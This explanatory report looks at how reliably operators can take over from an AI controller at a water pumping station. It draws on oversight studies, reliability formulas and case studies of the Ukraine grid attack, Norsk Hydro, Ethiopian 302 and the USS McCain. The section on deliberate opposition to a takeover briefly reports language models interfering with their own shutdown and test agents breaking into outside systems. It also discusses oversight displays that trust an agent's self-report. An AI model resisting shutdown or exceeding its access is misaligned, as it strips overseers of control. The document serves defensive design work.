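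The utility can reduce false alarms by waiting until the disagreement has lasted 15 minutes. The town uses about 60 cubic metres of water in that time, which is a small amount for this tank, but the same delay would be unacceptable for a process that goes wrong in seconds. Another option is a graded alarm, with an early-warning level above the tank level that calls for action. In *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant*, students ran a simplified plant simulation with two-state or three-state alarms. They performed better with the three-state alarms and trusted them more.

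An AI controller makes it harder to choose the alarm level. It deliberately lets the tank run down while electricity is expensive, so a low tank may be a sign of good planning. If the level often falls to 30%, an alarm at half full would sound on many ordinary days. An alarm at 25% would avoid this but leave only two hours of water. Comparing the command with the motor's current can give a much earlier warning if the pump fails to start, but it can't detect a bad command that the pump carries out correctly, such as an order to stay off all night. For that, the station still needs the level alarm, preferably a float switch connected to its own battery and telephone dialler.

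### How well people catch an AI system's errors

People who supervise AI systems miss many errors that trigger no alarm. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. They readily spotted defects that made the checks fail.

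Visible failures also seemed to make people more careful. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24 defects. With one correct task in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small, but an operator's suspicion may fade quickly once the controller seems to work again.

Better displays don't necessarily help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm judged answers from an AI agent that searches the web. Each participant used both a standard log of the agent's steps and a new display that listed the task's requirements and marked which ones the agent had met. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the log and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much in such a small study. The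 published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers either way. They were more confident in those mistakes with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log.

The marks on the new display came from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. The town's screen had the same problem. Making such a screen clearer could make the operator more confident without making her better informed.

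A person with a separate view of the physical result may contribute more. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a human who supervised a team of AI agents running X-ray experiments. In three experiments, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. The agents also caught errors, often by reading code and logs, and the human added a check on whether the results made physical sense.

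It is less clear how far these findings apply to experienced operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and evidence of over-reliance was much weaker in the other studies of experts in their own field. But expertise doesn't always prevent over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

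Experts can also struggle when false information is unlike anything in their normal work. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) tested eight experienced air traffic controllers on falsified surveillance data, with no AI involved. The controllers gained points for identifying attacks quickly and lost points for misses and wrong guesses. Every score was negative in both measured runs, although the average improved by almost half after a training video. Practice may explain part of the gain, since nobody repeated the test without the video. One controller said it is hard to stay alert to something that almost never happens.

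Operators may also be less likely to take over when doing so takes more effort, such as driving to a pumping station at three in the morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work.

None of these studies measured how often plant operators take over from a failing AI controller, so their percentages don't predict what would happen at the town's station. But they suggest that a person watching the controller's screen may miss a plausible error. Trusting a system that is usually right is reasonable on most days, so the utility needs something other than the operator's vigilance to prompt a check. A rule that operators compare the tank gauge with the screen on every shift would do this, even when no one suspects an error.

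### Authority to take over

An operator who has noticed the fault may still hesitate if she needs permission to take over or expects blame for a false alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for meaningful human control, which include that people know they may override the system, have trained on cases where it is wrong, and can override it without damaging their careers. If the utility judges its operators by how much it spends on electricity, every takeover hurts their evaluations, because the controller's job is to buy cheap power.

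Who has authority over a decision can depend on how much it affects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of air traffic control, where controllers make immediate decisions for their own sectors and can override a recommendation or ask others to verify it. When the risk is high, staff may temporarily disable some AI functions and return to manual procedures, and supervisors decide whether to switch the system on or off. The pumping utility could let any operator on shift take over one pump, but require a supervisor's approval to disconnect the controller from every station.

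How readily people should take over depends on the consequences of being wrong. If the town's operator turns the knob needlessly, the utility pays a little more for power and someone has to watch the tank, but if she waits too long, the town runs out of water. She should therefore act on fairly weak evidence. A written rule can save her from having to argue for the decision. For example, if the gauge and the screen differ by more than 10% for 15 minutes, she switches to hand and then phones the supervisor. An air traffic controller can't be so quick to dismiss a suspicious aircraft on the display, because it may be real.

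Returning control to the AI calls for stronger evidence than taking it away. The gauge and the screen may agree again because the fault is intermittent, or because the tank happens to be at the level where the reading froze. The operator knows what she saw, but usually not what caused it. The utility could therefore let her take control on her own, but leave the knob set to "hand" until a technician has found the cause.

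## How close can a manual fallback come to a guarantee?

A takeover at the town's pumping station can fail in three ways. Nobody may notice in time that the controller has gone wrong, the manual channel may be broken, or the people who respond may act wrongly or too late. Call the probabilities of these failures pn, pc and ph. The takeover succeeds only if none of them happens, so the chance that it fails is

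P(fail) = 1 − (1 − pn)(1 − pc)(1 − ph)

Each term covers only the failures that the earlier terms don't. For example, ph is the chance that people fail even though they have noticed the trouble and the knob works. The result is a probability per emergency, not per year.

The station's numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose one controller failure in twenty goes unnoticed until it is too late, so pn is 0.05, and people who notice the trouble fail one time in ten, so ph is 0.1. An engineer can calculate pc from how often hidden faults appear and how often staff check for them.

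### Faults that stay hidden until a test

The hand circuit sits idle, so a loose wire behind the hand contact goes unnoticed until somebody turns the knob. Staff therefore run proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden faults in idle equipment.

Suppose hidden faults appear in the hand circuit at a rate λ of 0.000002 per hour, and staff test it once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. The chance of a fault during the year is about λT, or 1.75%. A fault is as likely to appear in January as in December, so on average it has been there for half the interval when the test reveals it. The chance that the circuit is broken at a random moment is therefore

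pc ≈ λT/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment, derive the same formula with calculus. The chance that a component has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small, and the average of λt over the interval is λT/2. They also interpret the result as the share of time that the equipment is out of action. For the hand circuit, this averages 77 hours a year. In most years the circuit works throughout, but in the rare year with a fault it is typically dead for months.

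In an example from the slides with the same rate and yearly test, about 56 years pass before a test finds a single component broken, while a site with 25 such components finds a broken one roughly every second year. A utility with one pump therefore can't learn λ from its own records. Even if the true rate were five times as high, the utility would have a 42% chance of going ten years without a fault.

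Rates have to come from larger collections. The handbook *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) uses records mainly from Norwegian oil and gas sites. Over about 30 million operating hours, 542 level transmitters had 57 dangerous faults that stayed hidden until a test or an emergency. That is 1.9 faults per million hours, close to the rate in the example, although these were transmitters rather than hand switches. The rate ranged from 0.7 to 4.1 depending on how the transmitters measured the level, and the average was more than double the figure in the handbook's 2013 edition. An engineer who takes λ from a table should therefore expect it to be wrong by a factor of two or more.

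The formula also assumes that faults appear at a constant rate, which is doubtful for an old contact that is slowly corroding, and that each test leaves the circuit as good as new. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, this way of measuring reliability suits equipment that people need less than once a year. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the line between low and high demand as a key distinction in the process industry's safety standard. A new AI controller that needed a takeover every month would put the hand circuit in high demand, which the formula doesn't suit. Staff would discover many of the circuit's faults during emergencies instead of tests.

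A test must also be able to reveal the fault. Lundteigen (2007) shows that a Norwegian calculation method called PDS adds a separate term for failures that are independent of testing. If a routine test reveals only a share c of the hidden faults, and the rest wait for a complete test at a longer interval F, Ottermo and colleagues give

pc ≈ c × λT/2 + (1 − c) × λF/2

Suppose the station's staff turn the knob once a year while the PLC is running, which reveals 70% of the hidden faults. Every ten years they repeat the test with the PLC switched off, which reveals the rest. Then pc is 3.2% instead of 0.9%. Doing the routine test monthly would lower pc only to 2.7%, because the remaining faults can still stay hidden for up to ten years. Switching off the PLC at each yearly test would lower pc far more.

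Tests can also introduce faults. If a technician forgets to refit the hand circuit's fuse after one test in a thousand, the mistake lasts until the next test and adds 0.001 to pc, however short the interval is. With complete monthly tests, this is more than the 0.0007 that hidden faults add.

### The result for the pumping station

The table assumes complete tests that leave no mistakes behind.

| Case | pn | pc | ph | P(fail) |
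|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests | 0.05 | 0.0088 | 0.1 | 15.2% |
| Monthly tests | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.1 | 14.6% |
| Yearly tests, people fail less often | 0.05 | 0.0088 | 0.02 | 7.7% |
| Yearly tests, 5% chance of a shared failure | 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.1 | 19.5% |

In the last row, there is a 5% chance that whatever disabled the controller also disabled the hand circuit. The circuit works only if that didn't happen and it has no hidden faults of its own, so pc is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9912, or about 0.058.

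Testing twelve times as often lowers the chance of failure by less than one percentage point. Even a hand circuit that never broke would leave a 14.5% chance of failure, because the other two terms don't depend on it. Reducing ph from 0.1 to 0.02 halves the chance of failure. If somebody always noticed the trouble in time and nothing else changed, the chance of failure would be 10.8%. Once this station's knob is wired correctly and tested once a year, money spent on better wiring would mostly be wasted.

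The hand circuit still needs testing. If nobody tests it for ten years, its average chance of failure over that period rises to about 22%, and the chance at the end of the tenth year is higher still.

The utility has to multiply the chance of a failed takeover by the frequency of emergencies to find how often the town would run out of water. If the controller fails dangerously once every two years, a 15.2% chance of failure means one failed takeover about every 13 years. With ph at 0.02, it is one about every 26 years. Either level of protection is useful but falls short of a guarantee.

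### How often people fail

A human error probability of 0.1 is plausible based on published values. For chemical plants and similar sites, Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, gives typical values of 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm and 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress. The station's operator responds to an alarm, perhaps at three in the morning, so 0.1 seems closer.

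Analysts of nuclear plants often estimate the chance of human error from its parts. The web page *SPAR-H* describes a method of that name, which starts with 0.01 for working out what is happening and what to do, and 0.001 for carrying out a known procedure. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, explain that the analyst then multiplies these values by factors for the conditions. The eight factors include available time, stress and complexity. A takeover at the pump involves both kinds of task, so its value under normal conditions is about 0.011. Conditions that multiplied this by nine would raise it to 0.1. To keep it to 0.02, they could multiply it by no more than about two.

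Real takeovers rarely happen under normal conditions. Wen takes error ranges for single factors from a database compiled by the NRC's staff. The error probability runs from 1.4% to 17% depending on how familiar the situation is, from 3% to 28% depending on the quality of the information, and from 5.6% to 35% depending on time pressure and stress. An operator whose AI controller has just failed in a new way may face all three problems at once. If ph ranges from 0.01 to 0.35, P(fail) ranges from 6.8% to 38.8%, which is a much larger effect than any change to the wiring would have.

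The data behind such values are weak. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft by NRC staff, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty methods for estimating human error. They write that many of the conventional ones had no strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. Their database is meant to correct this. The NRC has also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how one of its newer methods turns working conditions into error probabilities. Wen's figures are also limited because the paper uses "AI" to mean ordinary control and shutdown systems and leaves machine-learning controllers to later research.

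A utility could measure ph with its own drills, but to show with 95% confidence that ph is below 0.1, its operators would have to complete 29 realistic takeovers without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.02 would take 149, or more than 12 years of monthly drills. Operators who know a drill is coming also tend to do better than they would on an ordinary night. Practice probably lowers ph, but a small utility will rarely be able to prove by how much.

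### Shared failures and the beta factor

The 5% in the table's last row is a guess. Engineers in functional safety, which covers safety equipment that depends on control systems, have a standard way to handle such figures, called the beta factor (β). It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. For a pair of components, it is also the chance that one fails given that the other has.

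*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) compares the usual values of β with operating experience. The international standard IEC 61508 estimates β using a checklist of about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. The result is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that makes decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. After reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, the researchers suggested values from 11% for pressure relief valves to 20% for fire dampers, roughly two to four times those in an earlier handbook.

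Even good records don't yield a single value for β. In one group, 54 level transmitters had failed, 13 of them in three events, one of which disabled nine transmitters at once. From these records, Hauge and colleagues calculated a β of 24%, 13% or 18%, depending on how they counted large events and what they assumed about the size of each group.

Beta limits what a utility can gain by duplicating equipment. Suppose the station has two identical hand circuits, either of which can start the pump. If their faults were unrelated, the chance that both are broken would be (λT)²/3, or 0.01%. With a β of 10%, shared faults add about βλT/2 and bring the total to roughly 0.1%. The second circuit still helps, but most of the remaining failures come from shared faults.

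A shared cause of failure does much more harm between the controller and the fallback than between two fallbacks. In the pair of hand circuits, β multiplies a small number because a circuit is rarely broken. But when anyone needs the knob, the controller has already failed, so the full 5% applies. At 1% instead of 5%, the takeover's chance of failure would be 16.1%. At 15%, the value Hauge and colleagues suggest for transmitters, it would be 28.0%.

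Their data come from groups of similar components, and a wired knob and a neural network have less in common than two transmitters do. A figure below 11% is therefore reasonable if the power supply, wiring and maintenance are also separate. But no field data support any particular value for an AI controller and a hand switch. The utility would benefit more from finding and removing shared parts than from refining the percentage.

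### Independence and software defects

Noticing, equipment and people are not independent of each other, although the formula multiplies their three probabilities. A storm can flood the station and also block the road to it. But if the knob is under water, the fallback fails whether or not the operator can reach it. When bad conditions raise all three probabilities together, more of the failures happen in the same emergencies, so the overall chance of failure is slightly lower than the formula gives for the same average probabilities.

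The harmful dependence is between these probabilities and the emergency itself. Suppose storms cover one day in a hundred but cause one in ten controller failures, and takeover fails 60% of the time in a storm and 15.2% otherwise. Weighting storms by how often they occur gives an overall takeover failure rate of 15.7%. The correct rate is 19.7%, which weights storms by their share of controller failures, because that is when takeovers happen. The same caution applies to ph, since a drill on a quiet morning measures operators' performance in conditions that may be unusual for a real takeover.

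Dependence is also dangerous when several layers of protection must all fail before harm occurs, because analysts then multiply the layers' failure probabilities and get a very small number. Wen calculates the risk for a vessel that separates gas from liquid and is protected by a control system, an operator who responds to alarms, an automatic safety system and a manual shutdown. Multiplying typical failure values for the four gives an accident probability of one in ten million. A second calculation, which models how the causes are connected, gives a result between 76 and 1,100 times as high. That calculation also uses different failure data, so dependence explains only part of the gap.

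Two of those four layers are people, and an operator who has misunderstood the alarm will probably misjudge the shutdown too. In the NRC's guide to SPAR-H, the analyst accounts for dependence between errors in a separate step, after multiplying in the factors for working conditions. A water utility that counts "operator responds" and "supervisor checks" as two layers should also account for dependence between them, especially if both people are looking at the same screen.

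The failure rate λ doesn't apply to software. Engineers can estimate it for wires by counting how often they come loose in a large sample, but a software defect is present from the first day and has no effect until a particular input arrives. Ottermo and colleagues class software failures as systematic, meaning that they are caused by mistakes rather than wear, and treat all systematic failures as dependent. They add that manufacturers' failure rates often omit systematic failures from installation and operation, which is one reason equipment performs worse in use than its certificate indicates.

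With a learned controller, the relevant inputs can also change. If a new factory changes the town's evening demand, a model that ran the pump well for two years might start to fail every night. Song and colleagues describe quantitative risk assessment for AI systems as an important open research area, though they are writing about general-purpose AI, not pump controllers.

The calculation avoids part of this problem. P(fail) assumes the controller has already failed, so calculating it doesn't require the controller's failure rate. A hand circuit without software also adds no unknown failure rate of its own, which is another argument for a wired knob. But the utility does need the controller's failure rate to estimate the years between failed takeovers, and the figures of 13 and 26 years rest on an invented rate of one controller failure every two years.

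### Deliberate opposition to a takeover

All these probabilities assume that faults are accidental. The formula λT/2 works because a fault such as a loose wire occurs independently of the controller's failure. An intruder can instead disable the fallback first and attack the pump weeks later. The hand circuit is broken 0.9% of the time by accident, but an intruder who can reach it could ensure that it is broken during every attack. If the intruder can't reach it, the 0.9% figure still applies.

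The designer therefore has to trace what the controller can change instead of estimating rates. Anyone who takes over the controller can change at least the same things, so one list covers both an intruder and a misbehaving AI. At the station with the properly wired knob, the controller's influence over the pump ends at the PLC's output contact, which the hand position disconnects. If the motor has a variable-speed drive on the same network, the drive belongs on the list, because the AI or an intruder could set its maximum speed to zero. The list should also include an electronic lock on the station's door and the software that decides which operator to call at night.

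A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed how separation can fail. The plant's safety controllers were separate from the equipment that normally ran the process, and were meant to shut it down in dangerous conditions. FireEye, a security company that responded to the attack, reported that the intruders gained remote access to an engineering computer that could program the safety controllers. They used it to install malicious software known as Triton. Each controller had a key switch with one position for normal running and another for loading new programs. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, said the key had been in the programming position. Some controllers then detected a fault and shut down the process, which led the owner to investigate.

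The safety system counted as separate, but its separation depended on a network connection and the position of a key. The owner could not have learned about either of these from a table of failure rates. A key left in the wrong position isn't a component fault, so the system would probably have passed a proof test of its shutdown function. The owner would have needed to check the key's position or fit an alarm to detect a key left in programming mode.

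The Triton intruders were people, but some evidence suggests that AI systems can also work against the people who control them. In experiments Palisade Research published in 2025, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an Anadolu Agency report on Anthropic's disclosure.

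None of these systems was running a pump, and a model that only forecasts water demand has no comparable abilities. But if a utility gives control to a general-purpose agent, the designer shouldn't assume that the agent can use only the connections on the network plan. A cautious designer would treat everything with a data connection to the controller as within the agent's reach, even if a password or firewall separates them.

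A controller can also counteract a takeover through its normal operation. Suppose the town has a second pumping station that feeds the same tank, and the operator switches only the first to manual control. She wants a full tank because she expects trouble overnight. The controller measures a level above its plan and cuts back the second pump, as it would to correct any other disturbance. A better controller cancels her changes more completely. To prevent this, she has to take over everything that affects the tank, or at least stop the controller from adjusting the rest.

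An intruder can interfere with the operators as well as the equipment. Falsifying the screen, as Stuxnet did, raises pn. Flooding the control room with alarms, or sending a convincing message to leave the knob alone, raises ph. If half of all such attacks go unnoticed until too late and the other figures stay the same, takeover fails 55% of the time, and in almost all of those failures the knob works. In that case, a gauge the intruder can't alter would help more than a second manual circuit.

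### When the equipment part of the guarantee holds

Under certain conditions, a utility can promise that the pump will respond to the operator, whatever the controller does:

- The hand circuit joins the path to the motor below everything that the controller, or anyone who has taken it over, can change. This includes drives, maintenance computers and settings such as the position of a key.
- In the hand position, the controller can neither block the operator's command nor take control back, and it can't undo the effect through other equipment.
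- The motor, the pump, the mains supply and the source of water are all in working order.
- Staff have recently tested the whole channel with the controller switched off, and nobody has altered the wiring since.
- The operator can get to the knob without a login, a door lock or a telephone system that depends on the controller's network.
- The controller did no serious damage before the takeover.

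Staff can check most of these conditions in advance. The mains supply and the water source can fail between checks, so the guarantee has to list them as exceptions. Hidden faults also leave a small chance of failure, given by λT/2, which a utility can reduce but not eliminate.

The last condition is the hardest to secure, because the controller fully controls the pump until somebody turns the knob. If it switches the motor on and off every few seconds for an hour, the windings may burn out, and the operator will then be unable to run the pump even if the hand circuit works perfectly. Sudden stops can also send pressure waves through the pipe and burst it. A badly trained controller could cause either failure without any intruder.

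The utility can limit this damage only with protection that acts before any person does. It could wire a timer into the auto circuit to block more than a few starts an hour, and fit a relay that cuts the current when the motor overheats. The timer has no effect in the hand position. The relay has to protect the motor in both positions, so it can block a manual start, and the operator needs to know how to reset it.

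## Have manual fallbacks worked when they were needed?

In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within six hours by closing switches by hand. In March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian airliner disconnected a faulty automatic system, couldn't turn the manual wheel that should have replaced it, and crashed. Both the crews and the pilots had manual controls that didn't depend on the automation, so independence alone doesn't explain why one takeover succeeded and the other failed.

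Investigators or operators have described these two cases in detail, along with three others from metalworking, shipping and spaceflight. All five involved ordinary automation, but a sixth case, from San Francisco in 2025, involved AI.

### Ukraine's power distributors, 2015

Dispatchers at three regional electricity distribution companies worked from control centres. To switch a power line on or off, they clicked on its circuit breaker on a screen, which sent a command over a network to the substation. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months and had stolen the passwords they needed, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

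At about 3:30 in the afternoon on 23 December, the attackers began to operate the dispatchers' computers remotely and open breakers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an American government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, reports that the dispatchers lost the use of their keyboards and mice but could still watch the attackers' actions on their screens. The alert says over 50 substations were affected. E-ISAC and SANS give a figure of at least 27 and suspect that it is too low, which it must be, because they also report that one of the companies lost 30.

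The dispatchers tried to regain control through the software. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) reports that staff at one company disabled an administrator's account at 4:10, but the attackers continued with another account. The staff then shut down the whole control system, and then the remote connection. Another company blocked remote access in time to save only one substation. Shutting everything down kept the attackers out, but the breakers they had opened stayed open.

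The attackers had also made it impossible to restart the computers and use them to close the breakers again. They corrupted the converters that passed commands from the network to the substation equipment, and neither the field staff nor the manufacturer could repair them. They wiped workstations and servers and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, which at one company disabled the telephone server and cut off internal calls to regional offices and substations.

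A flood of fake calls also blocked telephone lines that afternoon. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, later said that this slowed its response, because without its control screens it needed customers to report where the power was out. E-ISAC and SANS think the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers than to slow the response.

Only the equipment in the substations remained. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* describes how field staff drove out, switched each substation from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo's 80,000 affected customers all had power again by 6:56 that evening. The three companies took between three and six hours to restore power.

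#### Why the crews succeeded

None of the companies had a plan for a control system that worked against them. ICS-CERT attributes the quick recovery to their experience of running the grid manually. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, make the same point in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, saying that the operators already knew how to respond when lightning or a breakdown disabled equipment. E&E News adds that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. An American official interviewed about the attack praised the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

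The crews also had an easier task than the pilots of a failing aircraft. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) notes that the attack did no excessive damage to the grid itself, so the breakers still worked when crews reached them. A disconnected line also stays as it is until a crew arrives, and the harm comes from the hours without electricity. This six-hour outage did relatively little harm, though it could have killed people in a hard frost. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the day was unusually warm for December, above 10°C in many places, and that hospitals and important government buildings had their own generators.

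Customers had power again that evening, but the companies went without remote control for much longer. According to Idaho National Laboratory, staff were still operating the substations manually more than two months later. Lee and Conway put the loss of automation at almost a year. The two figures may measure different stages of the repair, but both are far longer than most people expect when they plan for a takeover.

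The companies could operate manually for so long because a distribution grid doesn't need constant adjustment. According to SANS, it keeps supplying power without its control system until a breaker changes position. Manual operation is still riskier, because dispatchers have no central view of the grid and every switching operation needs somebody on site.

#### Whether it would work elsewhere

ICS-CERT warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation, so it needs a thorough plan for running or shutting down safely. Its director, Marty Edwards, told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain with staff in one small region than with staff scattered across several states. Some people in the American industry wanted to restore manual controls for the most important equipment. The chief executive of Southern Company, a large utility, said the industry could be run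 by hand because it used to be. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of better cyberdefences was "a step backward".

As Thomas says, a manual breaker does not keep intruders out, but manual controls mattered in Ukraine because the attackers had got past the companies' defences. According to Lee and Conway, those defences included firewalls, antivirus software and access controls.

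The speed of attacks is a more serious difficulty. Lee and Conway say that the attackers returned in December 2016 with software that could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes the year before. Crews can't drive to substations any faster than they did in 2015, so a larger attack of this kind would leave each crew with more open breakers to reach.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment. Meyer (2019), in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by 'Extensive Cyber-Attack'*, reported that it affected IT systems in most of the company's business areas. Hydro isolated all its plants and switched to manual operation and procedures "as far as possible" (Hydro, 2019).

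Hydro's experience is partly evidence about running machines by hand and partly evidence about running a company without its databases. A factory that has lost its office systems may still have working furnaces and presses, but its staff no longer know which customer ordered what, to which dimensions, or where to send it. The BBC later reported that employees worked with pen and paper and that some molten-metal production lines switched to manual operation.

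The attack's effect on output varied widely between business areas. A week later, Hydro (2019) reported normal production in four of its five areas, though two of these, which made primary metal and rolled products, needed more manual operation than usual. The fifth area, Extruded Solutions, presses heated aluminium into shaped lengths. Three of its four units were producing at 70–80% of their normal rate, and the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill.

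Building Systems then recovered quickly. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* puts its average output at about 20%, and HARBOR Aluminum's *Extrusion production still down 50% at Hydro’s Building Systems unit* (2019) puts it at 40–50% a day later. By then, the other extrusion units had reached 80–85%. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 5* reports that on 5 April, seventeen days after the attack, the extrusion business was close to normal but still needed many workarounds, which varied by plant. The primary metal and rolling divisions also still needed extra manual work.

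The divisions probably differed because of what they make. A smelter produces much the same metal every day, so its staff can carry on for some time without new instructions. Building Systems makes many variants of parts for windows, doors and façades, so a worker can't cut a frame without seeing the order. If this is right, a manual fallback for a plant that makes parts to order needs printed orders and drawings at least as much as switches.

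The BBC reported that in some cases long-retired workers came back to help colleagues run things the old way. This fits the Ukrainian experience, but nobody has published a comparison of plants with and without such workers, so how much they contributed to the recovery is unknown. A company also can't plan on having its retirees available indefinitely.

Two days after the attack, Hydro reported that there had been no safety incidents. It estimated the cost of the first full week at 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in Extruded Solutions. Hydro was trying to reassure investors and customers, and "running as normal" doesn't show how much overtime normal output required. Its reports still make it fairly clear that the fallback kept most of the business going, and that one unit had almost no working fallback for the first week.

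### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, 2019

Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. A sensor on its left side wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high. In response, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, and the pilots had less than four minutes to respond.

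The pilots had two other ways to move the stabiliser. A thumb switch on each control column drove the same electric motor that MCAS used. If that motor moved the stabiliser wrongly, the pilots could disconnect it with a pair of cutout switches and turn a large wheel beside their knees, which moved the stabiliser through cables. The wheel needed no software or electricity, and it connected to the stabiliser downstream of MCAS. It was a good fallback by the rule that a manual control should bypass everything the failure can affect.

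The April 2019 preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators gives the sequence from the flight recorders. Before MCAS acted, the stabiliser stood at 4.6 on its scale, where lower settings push the nose down. MCAS moved it to 2.1. The pilots corrected a little with the thumb switch, and MCAS moved it again, to 0.4. The pilots brought it back to 2.3, and then the first officer called for the cutout switches. The switches worked, and the next MCAS command had no effect.

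But the stabiliser was still far from its original position, and the cutout had also disabled the thumb switches, so the crew could only move it with the wheel. About a minute later, the first officer tried to turn the wheel, and after eight seconds he reported that it wasn't working.

The wheel wasn't broken, but air pressing on the stabiliser resisted the movement the pilots needed. Both pilots were pulling hard on their control columns to stop the aircraft from diving. This raised the elevators, the hinged flaps at the back of the stabiliser, and the airflow over them produced the resisting force. That force grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so it nearly doubles between 250 and 350 knots. The aircraft had passed 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, with its engines still close to take-off power.

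About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the thumb switches moved the stabiliser again, so the crew had evidently reconnected the motor. They made two brief corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground within half a minute, killing everyone on board.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of December 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued in its published comments that proper crew management, under the procedures of the time, would have allowed a recovery. Using the thumb switches for longer before cutting out the motor would have made the wheel easier to turn, and so would reducing power. The crew would have had to do this while one pilot's column shook to warn of a stall and the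 instruments on the two sides showed different readings.

The wheel worked only within limits, which matters more to a designer than who was to blame. It was independent of the failed software, but the failure still affected it, because MCAS had moved the stabiliser to a position where the wheel was hardest to use. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because a mechanic turning the wheel on a parked aircraft feels no air load.

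The same fallback had worked a little over four months earlier. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia faced repeated nose-down commands from MCAS on another 737 MAX. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cutout switches, trimmed the aircraft by hand with the wheel and flew on to Jakarta. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, didn't use the cutout switches, and crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

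### USS John S. McCain, 2017

An officer on a ship's bridge can face the opposite problem, in which every control works but nobody knows which one is active. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait. The crew normally steered in a computer-assisted mode, but that morning they were using a backup manual mode, although nothing had failed.

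In this mode, one station could take over the steering without the other's agreement. The usual rule for transferring control of a merchant ship's engine, described earlier, prevents this.

According to the US Navy's report of November 2017, the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time, so he ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring console, to take over the engines. The sailors unintentionally moved the steering to that console too. The helmsman, whose wheel no longer had any effect, reported a loss of steering at 5:21.

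The transfer had also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep a straight course, so the ship began to turn left, towards other traffic. The captain ordered the crew to slow the ship, but the two propellers' controls weren't linked, and the sailor at first slowed only the left one. The right propeller stayed at the old speed for another 68 seconds, which tightened the turn.

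The crew had one more way to steer manually, from a station at the stern near the rudder. Sailors there took control, but only after it had already been transferred more than once. At 5:24, about three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC, killing ten sailors.

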